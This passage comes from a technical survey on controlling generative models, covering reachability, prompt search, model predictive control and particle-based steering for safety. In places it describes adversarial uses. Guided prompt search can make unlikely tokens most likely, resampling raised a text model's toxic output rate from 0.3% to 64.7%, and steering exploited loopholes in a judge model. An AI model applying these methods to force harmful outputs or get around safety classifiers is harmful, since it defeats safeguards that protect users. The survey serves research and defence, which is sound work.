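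Suppose two rooms each keep 90% of their warmth per step. The second also receives 10% of the first room's warmth, and only the first has a heater. Then $B = (1, 0)$ and $AB = (0.9, 0.1)$. These vectors point in different directions, so the matrix $[B, AB]$ has rank 2 and the heater can bring the rooms to any pair of temperatures. If the wall between them were perfectly insulated, $AB$ would be $(0.9, 0)$ and the heater could not affect the second room.

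However, the test ignores limits on the input. Warming only the second room by 1 degree in two steps takes an input of 10 degrees and then one of −9. A heater that cannot cool would leave the first room 9 degrees warmer. The test also doesn't measure how much energy it takes to reach a target, which matters for deciding at which steps to act.

Generative models are nonlinear, and no comparable test exists for them. Researchers have instead proved theorems under simplifying assumptions, searched for inputs that produce a given output, and estimated reachable sets by sampling.

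### Which meanings a prompt can bring about

When a language model draws its tokens at random, nearly every text has some probability after every prompt, so almost any text is technically reachable. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a stricter standard, under which a model is controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input makes the model produce that sentence with probability close to 1 within a limited number of steps. A sentence counts as meaningful if someone could assemble it from passages found on the Internet.

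They also replace exact wording with meaning, which they define as a class of sentences that a trained classifier treats as equivalent. This suits safety work, because a user who wants a model to write a threat will usually accept any wording.

In one model of a conversation, the language model and the user take turns adding a token. Controlling the last few tokens requires that, for any recent tokens and any desired next token, some choice of the earlier text makes the model produce that next token. Control is guaranteed if, whatever the rest of the text, changing the token at one particular position produces every possible next token exactly once. This second condition is very demanding because, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 50,000 substitutions would have to produce 50,000 different next tokens, while most one-word changes in ordinary text don't change the most likely next word.

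The conclusion that chatbots are controllable depends on the assumption that a well-trained model's map from one conversational state to the next, treated as a map between meanings, is effectively one-to-one and reaches every meaning. Soatto and colleagues did not test this assumption because the experiment would be too large, and they call it the most fragile element of their analysis. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) also describes their assumptions as strong. The experiments in *Taming AI Bots* examine whether models can judge the meaning of complete sentences, not whether prompts can steer them.

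Soatto and colleagues also describe a defence against an adversary who tries to make a conversation toxic in as few turns as possible. The designer can add a second control input, such as a standing instruction, to delay that moment. A program could also simulate continuations of an unfinished text to estimate the probability of a toxic ending, and intervene early. The designer's input should leave harmless conversations alone, but the proposed penalty on changes does not enforce this. It weights each change by $e^{\phi}-1$, where $\phi$ is the toxicity, so changes to harmless text have zero weight and go unpenalised.

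### What short prompts can reach

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) drops the restriction to meaningful sentences, because gibberish can also steer a model. The paper combines a theorem about the limits of prompting with a search for what prompts can achieve.

The theorem concerns *self-attention*, the component of a transformer in which the positions of a text exchange information. At each position $i$, it computes a weighted average of vectors from all the tokens. Some of these tokens belong to an imposed text that the controller cannot change, and $k$ of them are control tokens. Let $\bar{Y}_i$ be the output that the imposed text would give alone, and $g_i$ its total weight before the averaging. To reach a target exactly, the control tokens have to cancel the part of $\bar{Y}_i$ that is perpendicular to it, written $\bar{Y}_{i,\perp}$. Each control token can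 contribute at most $e^{\alpha}\sigma_v M_u$, where $M_u$ is the largest allowed length of its vector, $\sigma_v$ is the most that the layer can stretch a vector, and $e^{\alpha}$ is an upper limit on the attention weight. The target is therefore unreachable if, at any position,

$$\|\bar{Y}_{i,\perp}\| > k\,\frac{e^{\alpha}\,\sigma_v M_u}{g_i}.$$

Suppose that 100 imposed tokens have weight 1 each, that $\sigma_v M_u = 1$ and that $e^{\alpha} = 1$. Each control token can then cancel at most 0.01, so at least 50 are needed to cancel a perpendicular part of 0.5. With $\alpha = 5$, the limit rises to 1.48 per token, and the theorem no longer rules out reaching the target with a single control token. A real model has many such layers with other components between them, so the bound shows how control can fail in one layer but doesn't identify any text that the whole model cannot write.

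Bhargava and colleagues took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for a short prompt to place before each passage that would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. The search programs repeatedly swapped tokens in the prompt and kept the changes that helped. With at most ten prompt tokens, they succeeded more than 97% of the time when the target was the token that actually followed in Wikipedia, on 5,000 passages and all three models tested. They succeeded at least 85% of the time when the target was one of the 75 tokens to which the model assigned the highest probabilities.

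For targets drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, the success rate on Falcon-7b fell to 46%. Among the tokens the search did reach, however, a token's original likelihood was almost unrelated to the length of the prompt needed. Adding four or fewer prompt tokens made some of the least likely tokens the most likely. A low probability under ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence that an output cannot be reached.

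These percentages are lower limits, since a better search might succeed where this one failed. They also apply only to a single token, and forcing one word is much easier than forcing a paragraph. The models were Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, all from 2023. *GenCtrl* has since tested chat models from 2025, but with ordinary requests instead of a search for unusual prompts.

### Outputs that some input must produce

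Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that for many common designs every output has an input that produces it, whatever the safety training. The argument for a typical layer is short. The correction $f$ that the layer adds to its input depends only on a version of that input rescaled to a limited size:

$$g(x) = x + f(\text{rescaled } x).$$

The correction is bounded because the rescaled input is bounded. In one dimension, suppose the correction always lies between −3 and 3 and the desired output is $y$. The input $y-4$ then gives an output below $y$, and the input $y+4$ gives one above it. Because the layer is continuous, some input in between gives exactly $y$. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to any number of dimensions, and the result also holds for a stack of such layers.

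For language models, the inputs in this theorem are vectors, which do not have to correspond to words. Jiang and Haghtalab used such vectors to make the last layer of GPT-2 produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, published years after the model was trained. Someone who can only type text can supply far fewer inputs, and the theorem does not cover that case.

Image samplers that add no noise during sampling still start from a noise vector, so for practically any picture there is a starting noise that leads to it. That noise may be so unusual that a random draw would almost never produce it. Users can't choose the noise when a service draws it for them, but they can when they run the model on their own computer.

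The theorem gives no efficient way to find the input, and an attacker also has to know the desired output. A person who can already write a harmful text gains little from making a model repeat it. The risk is more serious with a robot, because an attacker may know exactly which movement would cause damage.

The last step from activations to tokens can still make some outputs unreachable. A language model scores each token by multiplying its final activation by the token's vector. If three tokens had the one-dimensional vectors 0, 0.5 and 1, the middle one could never score higher than both of the others. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) mentions a similar limit, the *softmax bottleneck*, which can leave a model unable to predict some tokens. This may be why Bhargava and colleagues failed to reach some tokens.

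*Reachability and asymptotics of Gaussian Transformer dynamics* (2026) proves a different limit for an idealised transformer whose inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Even if an engineer can choose every layer's weights freely, the distribution can only become another Gaussian that spreads in the same number of dimensions.

### Estimating the reachable set from samples

*GenCtrl*, which researchers at Apple and two universities published in January 2026, needs no access to a model's internals. In a dialogue, the starting state is the opening context, the control input at each turn is the user's request or feedback, and a program measures each reply. Steering methods usually assume that the model can produce the desired output, that it can do so from every opening context, and that the output follows the request. GenCtrl's toolkit tests each assumption separately.

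Prompts are made of discrete tokens, so a model that always picks the most likely token can produce only a countable number of measurements. It would be pointless to ask whether the model can reach a formality score of exactly one third. *GenCtrl* instead accepts any score within a tolerance $\gamma$ of the target and divides the range of scores into $N$ bins of that width. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the range from 0 to 1 has 10 bins. Categories such as "safe" and "unsafe" don't need this rounding.

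To estimate the reachable set from one opening, the program draws a sequence of inputs at random, runs the dialogue for $t$ turns, measures the last reply and repeats this $m$ times. The user chooses a threshold $p$ and disregards bins that the sampled inputs reach with a smaller probability. One run misses a bin of probability $p$ or more with a chance of at most $1-p$, and $m$ independent runs all miss it with a chance of at most $(1-p)^m$. The chance of missing any of up to $N$ such bins is then at most $N(1-p)^m$. Requiring this to be no more than $\delta$, and requiring at least as many samples as bins, gives

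$$m \ge \max\!\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right).$$

For two categories and $p = \delta = 0.05$, the fraction is $\log 0.025 / \log 0.95 = 71.9$, so 72 samples are enough. The formula does not depend on model size or dialogue length. For the ten formality bins it gives 104, though about 40 would have been enough in a check with the language model Gemma3-4B. A smaller $p$ requires more samples. *GenCtrl* gives 2,204 samples for one worked example with 8 bins and $p = 0.001$, but the formula gives 5,073. With 2,204 samples, the guaranteed confidence would be 12% instead of 95%.

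Controllability requires the same outputs to be reachable from many openings. The program samples $k$ openings, estimates the reachable set of each and keeps only the bins that appear in all of them. A bin that fewer than 90% of openings can reach survives this with a probability below $0.9^k$. In general, if $\alpha$ is the share of openings that may fail, the toolkit requires

$$k \ge \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)},$$

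where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error and $\delta_C$ the accepted risk of exceeding it. Each of the $k$ estimates can also go wrong, so each has to be much more reliable than 95% for the final result to have 95% confidence. With ten bins, $\alpha = 0.1$ and the other tolerances at 0.05, this comes to roughly 60 openings with 200 dialogues each, or about 12,000 dialogues.

### Control was fragile even on simple tasks

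The main language tests in *GenCtrl* used three small chat models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. In one task, each model had to write a story with a given degree of formality. After each attempt, it received automated feedback on how formal the story was and whether this was too much or too little. None of the models covered the full range within five turns without examples in the prompt, but two did with five examples. The table gives the share of the requested range that was reachable from at least 90% of openings with five examples in the prompt.

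| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | Incomplete | All | All |
| Average word length, 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| Text length, 1 to 10 characters | Below 80% | Below 80% | 80% |
| An even or an odd number | Incomplete | All | Incomplete |

*GenCtrl* found that success on one task did not predict success on another, and that feedback did not reliably bring a model closer to the target. When asked for a formality of 25.7%, Qwen3-4B produced 12.3%, then 25.2% after one correction. When asked for 96.3%, it produced 99.7% and was still at 99.6% after three corrections. Larger versions of Qwen3 covered more of the range, but when given no examples, even the 14-billion-parameter version missed the requested formality by about 25 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for random scores. *GenCtrl* did not test the strongest commercial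 models, which are far more capable and would probably do better.

Image models had similar trouble. When the prompt requested a number of objects from 0 to 20 on a white background, the best model, FLUX-s, was typically off by 3.5 objects. The models also tended to put an object in the centre when the prompt named a corner. *GenCtrl*'s detailed results show that two models, FLUX-s and SDXL, covered the whole range of colour saturation, although its summary calls the models uncontrollable on this attribute. The correlation between the saturation requested and the saturation of their pictures was below 0.1. These two models are still controllable by the formal definition, because each level of saturation can be reached with some request. To use this, a controller would first have to learn which request leads to which level.

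### What a negative result says about safety

Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 72 ordinary prompts and gets no unsafe reply. The tester can then be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of replies to such prompts are unsafe. A service that answers a million of these prompts a day could still give nearly 50,000 unsafe replies daily. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 36,900 prompts, again with no unsafe reply.

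Even that figure is a poor guide to what an adversary could do, because an adversary does not draw prompts from the tester's distribution. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, which allows about $10^{48}$ prompts of ten tokens. If one of them caused an unsafe reply, random sampling would almost certainly miss it, but a guided search like the one Bhargava and colleagues used might find it. *GenCtrl* states that its guarantees do not carry over to other input distributions and lists adversarial inputs as a future use.

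One successful prompt proves that a harmful output is reachable, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the output is unreachable. For a desirable output, failure is more informative, because ordinary users won't get an output that ordinary requests never produce. A defender who can respond at every step also needs to know the states from which an unsafe ending is unavoidable. Backward reachable tubes describe these states.

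Positive results can also mislead, particularly in activation steering. Suppose a linear model approximates the layers and the controller may add any vector to all the activations, so that $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + u_k$. Here $B$ is the identity matrix, which has full rank, so the input $u_k = x^* - Ax_k$ reaches any target $x^*$ in one step. This "controllability" comes entirely from the unrestricted input and would hold for any $A$, even one that had nothing to do with language.

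Ordinary text produces activations in only part of the activation space. *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests* (2026) measures that part from the covariance of a layer's activations over a data set, keeping the smallest number of directions that account for nearly all the variance. If three directions had variances of 90, 9 and 1, the first two would account for 99%. A push of 5 would be about half a standard deviation along the first direction but five standard deviations along the third, where the later layers would have to process activations that rarely occurred in training. The rank test doesn't measure whether the resulting text would still be readable.

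Restricting the inputs to high-variance directions makes the test more meaningful, but a direction can vary a great deal and still have little effect on the output. Measuring fluency along with safety is a more direct check. If each finished text is classed as safe or unsafe and as fluent or garbled, there are four categories, and *GenCtrl*'s formula with $p = \delta = 0.05$ requires 86 samples. The steering method passes only if "safe and fluent" appears among the results for nearly every opening.

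## Choosing how far ahead to plan

Once a reachability test shows that safe, fluent outputs exist, a program still has to find the inputs that lead to them. The value function would give the best input at every state, but no one can compute it exactly for an image model. A program can instead search over all the remaining inputs at once, but this takes a lot of memory. *Receding-horizon control*, also called model predictive control (MPC), runs a smaller search at every step.

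### Plan, act and plan again

At each step, a program predicts the result of a candidate series of inputs and adjusts the inputs to lower the predicted cost. It applies only the first input, then plans again from the resulting state. Engineers use this loop in chemical plants and robots, where predictions always contain some error and new measurements correct it. For a generative model, the base model can make the predictions.

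A plan's *horizon* is the length of time it covers. In the earlier one-number example, which starts at 0 with a target of 1 and $\lambda = 10$, the best plan applies a constant input of 0.91 and has a total cost of 0.91. If the program instead plans only 0.1 time units ahead and applies the terminal cost at the end of that horizon, its first input is 5, because it acts as if the run were about to end. The state finishes at 0.99, closer to the target than under the best plan, but the total cost rises to 2.5. With a horizon of 0.5, the total cost is 0.99. A short horizon can thus cause a needlessly large departure from the base model even when the state reaches the target.

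In *ConicFlow*, Khalafi, Cho and colleagues (2026) prove an upper bound on this loss for linear flows with convex costs. The extra cost is at most a constant times $(N-H)/N$, where $N$ is the number of steps in the run and $H$ is the number each plan covers. In a run of 50 steps, lengthening the plan from 5 to 25 steps lowers the bound from 0.9 to 0.5 times the constant. They also propose letting the base model continue from the end of the window and evaluating the terminal cost on the predicted finished sample. This gives a tighter bound when the flow changes slowly, but the prediction still assumes that no input will follow the window. It would change nothing in the one-number example, because the base model does not move. Such plans can also include hard constraints, which *AegisFlow* (2026) handles by adding a barrier term to the cost.

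Shen, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2022) described an early version of the loop for image generation in *Conditional Diffusion with Less Explicit Guidance via Model Predictive Control*. They used it when a guidance signal existed at only a few noise levels. At the other levels, their program simulated unguided denoising until it reached a level with a signal, then used backpropagation to calculate how the current noisy image should change. On Stable Diffusion, an open image model, they measured the cosine similarity between the resulting direction and the model's own guidance, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The similarity was above 0.99 even when the simulation covered 500 of the 1,000 time steps, and above 0.80 when it covered 900.

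Backpropagation has to store the intermediate results of every simulated step, and about ten denoising steps exceeded the memory of an 80 GB graphics card. A high guidance weight also amplified small errors. It could reduce a similarity of 0.9999 to 0.992, and the samples drifted away from the reference run as such steps accumulated.

### MPC-Flow

Webber, Denker and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Inverse Problems with Flow-based Models via Model Predictive Control*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reduce the memory needed by simulating the future in a few large steps. Their method, MPC-Flow, works with noise-free flow samplers. Time runs from noise at 0 to the finished sample at 1, so the clean-sample prediction is $\hat{x} = x + (1-t)\,v(x,t)$. The main version plans all the way to the end:

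1. Divide the remaining time, from $t$ to 1, into $K$ equal stretches.
2. Simulate one large step per stretch, with inputs $u_0, \dots, u_{K-1}$.
3. Add up the input energy and the terminal cost, $\sum_k \frac{1-t}{K}\|u_k\|^2 + \lambda\, c(x_K)$, where $x_K$ is the simulated endpoint.
4. Adjust the inputs by gradient descent. The image restoration tests used 20 updates.
5. Apply $u_0$ for one ordinary sampling step and return to the first line.

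With $K = 3$, each stretch covers a third of the run at the start and a thirtieth when a tenth of the run remains. The plan is therefore coarse early on and finer towards the end. The gradient has to pass through $K-1$ nested evaluations of the network.

With $K = 1$ there is no such evaluation, because the simulation makes a single leap to the end:

$$\min_u\; (1-t)\|u\|^2 + \lambda\, c(x'), \qquad x' = x + (1-t)\big(v(x,t) + u\big) = \hat{x} + (1-t)\,u .$$

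The network computes $v(x,t)$ once, before the search for $u$ begins, and the value does not depend on $u$, so the gradient passes only through the terminal cost. In a safety application, it would pass through the classifier and, in many models, the decoder that turns the model's internal representation into pixels. In the one-number example, $K = 1$ gives the exact answer of 0.91 because the base model's path is a straight line. The path of a real sample curves, so a single step misses the true endpoint.

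The remaining version, MPC-Δt, plans only the next sampling step, of length $\Delta t$. It looks for the input that minimises

$$\|u\|^2 + \lambda\, c\big(\hat{x}(x_{t+\Delta t})\big), \qquad x_{t+\Delta t} = x + \Delta t\,\big(v(x,t)+u\big).$$

The clean-sample prediction now starts from the state after the step, so it depends on the input. Each update therefore needs one backward pass through the network, which computes the same pullback as in Variational Optimal Guidance.

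### What replanning adds

Webber and colleagues prove two theorems about their method. If the program plans to the end at every step and solves each problem exactly, it applies the same inputs as the globally optimal plan. This follows from Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the plan has reached. Exact replanning of a noise-free sampler therefore cannot improve on planning once. In practice, replanning helps because it can offset errors, such as those from the coarse simulation or an unfinished search, just as feedback offsets a disturbance.

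The other theorem is that a one-step plan is globally optimal if the cost at the end of the step is the value function $V$. In the one-number example, a plan that covers 0.1 time units and ends with $V$ gives an input of 0.91, whereas the same plan with the plain terminal cost gives 5. $V$ is not the only cost that works, since adding a constant to it leaves the inputs unchanged. But a cost that slopes differently from $V$ will generally lead to different inputs, so the horizon can be short only if the estimate of the cost beyond it is good.

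Both theorems assume continuous time and exact solutions, so they do not guarantee anything about the programs in the experiments.

### Predicting the endpoint from a noisy state

MPC-Δt replaces the unknown value function with the terminal cost of the clean-sample prediction:

$$V(x,t) \approx \lambda\, c\big(x + (1-t)\,v(x,t)\big).$$

This ignores later inputs and assumes that the rest of the path is straight. The second assumption fails badly at high noise. In the toy data set with outcomes +1 and −1, a sample at 0.5 in an 80% noise mixture has a clean-sample prediction of 0.155, although the noise-free sampler will carry it to +1. If the terminal cost is the squared distance from +1, the sample needs no intervention, but the approximation puts the remaining cost at $0.71\lambda$, so the program pushes it anyway.

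Webber and colleagues measured this error in two dimensions. They trained a small flow model to turn noise into points on the edge of a hexagon and set one corner as the target. With so few dimensions, they could compute the true value function numerically. The one-step estimate was far off near the start and improved as sampling went on, so MPC-Δt missed the optimal path early in the run and followed it later. The version that plans to the end came closer to the optimal path as $K$ increased.

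One response is to delay the guidance. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) multiplies its guidance by a factor that starts at zero and grows as the predictions become reliable. This avoids early mistakes, but it also weakens the guidance early on, when small pushes have large effects.

A more accurate predictor can keep the early steps useful. A *flow map* is a network that learns to jump directly from a noisy state to where the noise-free sampler would take it. In the toy example, an ideal flow map would predict +1 instead of 0.155. Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, trained one for the image model FLUX.1 [dev] in about four hours on eight graphics cards. They steered unfinished images by having a model that answers questions about pictures judge the flow map's predictions. On a benchmark of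 600 prompts, steering with the ordinary clean-sample prediction satisfied 72.9% of the criteria, slightly less than generating many images and keeping the best (73.8%). Both methods used 11,520 network evaluations. Steering with the flow map reached 74.9% with 3,840 evaluations, and a two-step flow map reached 75.6% with 6,720.

On GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects, colours and positions, the flow map scored 0.79. Four steps of ordinary sampling scored 0.75, no better than the one-step prediction, so a few coarse steps are evidently not always enough to find the endpoint. The best overall result on the 600-prompt benchmark came from choosing among finished images from a different fast model, FLUX.1 [schnell], without steering. Sabour and colleagues also found that their search could exploit loopholes in loosely worded questions to the judge, a risk for any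 safety classifier that a program optimises against.

A filter can use a rough prediction more easily than a planner can, because it only needs to detect a problem. *InGuard* (2026) checks the prompt, changes it if it is risky, and runs a detector on a one-step estimate of the clean image partway through generation. Across five image models, the full system had a safety rate of 97.9 to 98.8% and disturbed harmless requests 57.5 to 73.5% less than a guardrail outside the model. These figures do not measure the separate contribution of the mid-generation check.

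### Restoring damaged images

In its main tests, MPC-Flow reconstructed an image from a damaged or incomplete measurement, with the mismatch between the two as the terminal cost. One test used 64 × 64-pixel scans of the abdomen and simulated X-ray measurements from only 18 angles. The model had only about 8 million parameters, so the whole series of inputs could also be optimised for comparison. As $K$ increased, MPC-Flow's reconstructions became better than those of this supposedly optimal plan. This does not contradict the theorem, because the full search can settle on a plan that is only locally the best, and several easier searches may find a better one.

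Webber and colleagues compared several methods on 100 test images from CelebA, a collection of face photographs. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better and a gain of 3 roughly halves the squared error. FlowGrad and OC-Flow optimise the whole path, while PnP-Flow is a specialised restoration method.

| Method | Removing noise | Doubling resolution | Filling in 70% of pixels | Undoing a nonlinear blur | Seconds per image |
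|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC-Δt | 31.6 | 31.9 | 32.8 | 25.4 | 89 |
| MPC-Flow, K = 1 | 27.3 | 18.0 | 18.3 | 17.6 | 2 |
| MPC-Flow, K = 3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 33.3 | 21.7 | 175 |
| FlowGrad | 26.1 | 29.7 | 29.2 | 20.0 | 316 |
| OC-Flow | 19.4 | 25.0 | 16.8 | 20.2 | 235 |
| PnP-Flow | 32.5 | 31.5 | 33.5 | 22.2 | 6 |

MPC-Δt and the three-step version beat both whole-path methods on every task and took less time. The paper draws the same conclusion about all versions of MPC-Flow, but its figures do not support that for $K = 1$, which did worse than at least one of the whole-path methods on four of the six tasks. PnP-Flow was usually the most accurate and took only 6 seconds. A longer horizon did not always give better results, since MPC-Δt outperformed the three-step version on five of the six tasks in half the time.

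$K = 1$ fails because the terminal cost does not depend on pixels missing from the measurement. The gradient at those pixels is zero, so the program applies no control to them. They lag behind the known pixels, which change quickly, and the finished picture shows a grid. MPC-Δt avoids this because its gradient passes through the network, which has learned how neighbouring pixels relate. A safety classifier that reacts to one object in a picture could cause a similar mismatch between that object and its surroundings.

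The advantage of $K = 1$ is that it runs on very large models. Webber and colleagues applied it to FLUX.2, an image model with 32 billion parameters, on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. To fit the model on the card, they stored each parameter in 4 bits, which makes backpropagation through the network inaccurate. They used the method to colour black-and-white photographs, with 28 sampling steps and 20 updates per step. Control raised peak memory from 17.7 to 18.4 GB and the time per image from 53 to 101 seconds. It also raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 18.0 to 23.8. FlowChef, a similar method with no penalty on the size of the input, reached 21.3 in 92 seconds.

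None of these experiments concerned safety. In restoration, the quantity to reduce is the distance to a known measurement, which usually provides a clear direction to move in. A safety classifier may give nearly the same score to every clearly harmful picture and so provide almost no gradient. Shen and colleagues had a related problem when they scored decoded images with CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. The resulting direction had a similarity of only about 0.01 to Stable Diffusion's own guidance.

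### Keeping the promising samples

A program can also plan without gradients by running several samples at once and favoring the ones that look best. It can then use any rule as a safety score, including a list of banned objects or a classifier available only as an outside service. In *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) call their version *Feynman–Kac steering* and the partial samples *particles*. At a few chosen steps, the program scores each particle's clean-sample prediction and draws a new set of particles from the old one. High-scoring particles may appear several times, and low-scoring ones tend to disappear. Fresh noise then makes the copies diverge.

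Suppose four particles have safety scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and each draw picks a particle with probability proportional to $e^{5 \times \text{score}}$. The probabilities are then 72%, 16%, 10% and 2%, so the new set contains on average about three copies of the best particle. In one variant, later checks use only the change in score since the last check, which avoids rewarding the same quality twice. As the number of particles grows, the results approach the tilted distribution. Selection can also favour some starting noises over others, which a controller that only pushes samples cannot do.

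With four particles, Feynman–Kac steering raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 0.51 to 0.63, while generating four images and keeping the best raised it to 0.62. On version 1.5, Feynman–Kac steering scored 0.54 in 8.1 seconds, while steering a single sample with gradients scored 0.45 in 20 seconds.

The method was much more useful for rare outcomes. MDLM, a diffusion model for text, produced toxic text in 0.3% of its samples, so eight independent samples would include a toxic one about 2.4% of the time. Singhal and colleagues raised the rate to 64.7% by using eight particles with toxicity as the goal. A tester can use this to look for harmful outputs that random sampling would miss, but an attacker with access to the running model can do the same.

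Selection achieves little if every particle at a check is unsafe. Repeated copying can also leave only near-duplicates, so *VASR* (2026) changes how copies are drawn to preserve variety. In a noise-free flow sampler, all copies of a particle follow the same path and end as the same picture. *Test-Time Scaling of Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models with Noise-Rejuvenated Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) therefore adds noise when it makes copies.

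Poor early predictions are as much of a problem here as in MPC-Flow. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the one-step prediction with a preview from several coarse denoising steps. Its method, TRAILMIX, also sets the selection strength at each check to the smallest value that brings the weighted average score up to a target. For the four particles above, a target of 0.8 requires a strength of about 5. If their unweighted average were already above 0.8, the strength at a first check would be zero. The table shows the paper's results for the image model SDXL.

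| Method | GenEval score, out of 100 | Rare combinations of objects, out of 100 | Network evaluations | Images scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 54.0 | 55.4 | 200 | 1 |
| Best of 4 | 63.0 | 62.7 | 800 | 4 |
| Best of 8 | 69.2 | 62.7 | 1,600 | 8 |
| Feynman–Kac steering, 4 particles | 61.4 | 60.0 | 800 | 24 |
| TRAILMIX, 4 particles | 69.4 | 69.0 | 928 | 12 |

In these tests, Feynman–Kac steering did slightly worse than picking the best of four finished images, whereas Singhal and colleagues had found it slightly better. Selection based on one-step predictions seems to add little on ordinary prompts. TRAILMIX matched the best of eight on GenEval with 42% fewer network evaluations, and its lead was largest on rare combinations. But with only two particles, it fell behind both simpler methods. Anyone who proposes a planning method for safety should likewise compare it with generating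 several finished outputs and keeping the safest, using the same total compute.

### Looking ahead in text

A language model has no clean-sample prediction, so the only way to see how a sentence ends is to generate the rest of it. *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies the receding-horizon loop to steps of reasoning. Its method, Predictive-Decoding, has the model write several continuations, each a few steps long. It draws one at random, weighting each by an exponential of the probability the model assigns to it. It keeps only the first step of the chosen continuation, then repeats the process. An outside score can also replace the model's probability.

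Ma and colleagues varied the planning horizon with Llama 3 8B, which is now far behind the best models. GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. Computation is measured relative to ordinary decoding on GSM8K.

| Steps of foresight | Computation | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 71.3% | 44.3% |
| 1 | 3.6 | 77.0% | 45.1% |
| 2 | 7.2 | 76.4% | 48.8% |
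| 4 | 14.4 | 77.9% | 52.4% |
| 6 | 21.5 | 78.5% | 57.3% |

Computation grew in proportion to the planning horizon, but the benefit depended on the task. Planning one step ahead brought most of the gain in mathematics and almost none in programming, where accuracy kept rising up to six steps. Even in mathematics, a better use of the computation was to write eight complete solutions and take the most common answer, which gave 80.9% accuracy for 8 times the computation of ordinary decoding.

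Foresight did not always improve the model's judgement either. When GPT-3.5 rated its progress on simulated household tasks, three steps of foresight raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.13 to 0.29. For Llama 3 on mathematics, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.38.

The computation per output token depends on how often the program plans and how far ahead. If it writes $m$ continuations of $h$ tokens each after every $s$ tokens of output, it generates $mh/s$ extra tokens per output token. Transfer Q\*, which writes ten full continuations for every token, generates about 2,500 extra tokens per output token in a 500-token reply, since 250 tokens remain on average. Limiting the continuations to 20 tokens reduces this to 200, and also planning only once every 20 tokens reduces it to 10.

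*Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recommends planning over segments of text for a related reason. The consequences of choosing a single token appear many decisions later, and there are too many possible whole responses to search.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses a much lighter form of lookahead for safety. A model may refuse a harmful request at the beginning of a reply but carry on once it has begun to comply. To catch this, the program copies the text so far about every 100 tokens and adds the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model then writes a short continuation. If this is a refusal, the program returns it to the user and stops the original reply. Otherwise it discards the copy. A lookahead of 20 tokens adds only 0.2 tokens per token of output, because the model writes just one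 continuation at each check and the program reuses the stored computation for the earlier text.

This check depends on the model's own training to refuse, so it cannot catch harm that the model would not detect at the start of a reply. Up to 100 tokens can also reach the reader between checks unless the service holds them back. More frequent checks would shorten this gap but require proportionally more computation. With 20-token lookaheads every 10 tokens, the program would generate two extra tokens for each one it shows. A trained predictor can replace some of this extra generation. One version of *Any-Depth Alignment* reads the model's activations after the inserted marker without generating any text, and *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) uses a small learned critic inside a lookahead search.

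## Constraining the finished sample or every step

The planners described so far treat harm as a cost, which an optimiser can trade against other costs. A hard limit instead rules out some outputs altogether, such as any robot path that crosses an obstacle. Anyone steering a diffusion model under such a limit has to decide whether it applies to every noisy intermediate sample or only to the finished one. Most of the evidence on this choice comes from robotics, where a *diffusion planner* turns noise into a list of future positions, speeds and forces, just as an image model turns noise into a picture.

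### Correcting every noisy sample

The most direct method moves each intermediate sample to the nearest allowed point. Christopher, Baek and Fioretto (2024), in *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models*, do this after every update:

$$x \leftarrow P_S\big(x + \gamma\, s_t(x) + \sqrt{2\gamma}\,\varepsilon\big), \qquad P_S(z) = \arg\min_{y \in S} \|y - z\|^2 .$$

Here $S$ is the set of allowed samples, $s_t$ is the score, $\gamma$ is the step size and $\varepsilon$ is fresh noise. The finished sample is certain to lie in $S$ if $S$ is convex, meaning that $S$ contains the straight line between any two of its points. The space around an obstacle is not convex, but the method still found a collision-free path every time on two maps with obstacles that were absent from the training data. An ordinary diffusion planner succeeded in 77% and 53% of runs on these maps, and correcting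 its paths once at the end did not raise either figure. In another test, the constraint fixed the porosity of a material in microscope images. A single correction at the end satisfied the constraint but visibly damaged the images.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, tighten the limit gradually. They express it as a safety score $b(x)$ that is positive inside the allowed set. At each step, their program finds the smallest change $u$ to the base model's velocity $v$ that satisfies a control barrier condition, which in its simplest form is

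$$\nabla b(x)\cdot(v+u) \ge -\kappa\, b(x), \qquad \kappa > 0 .$$

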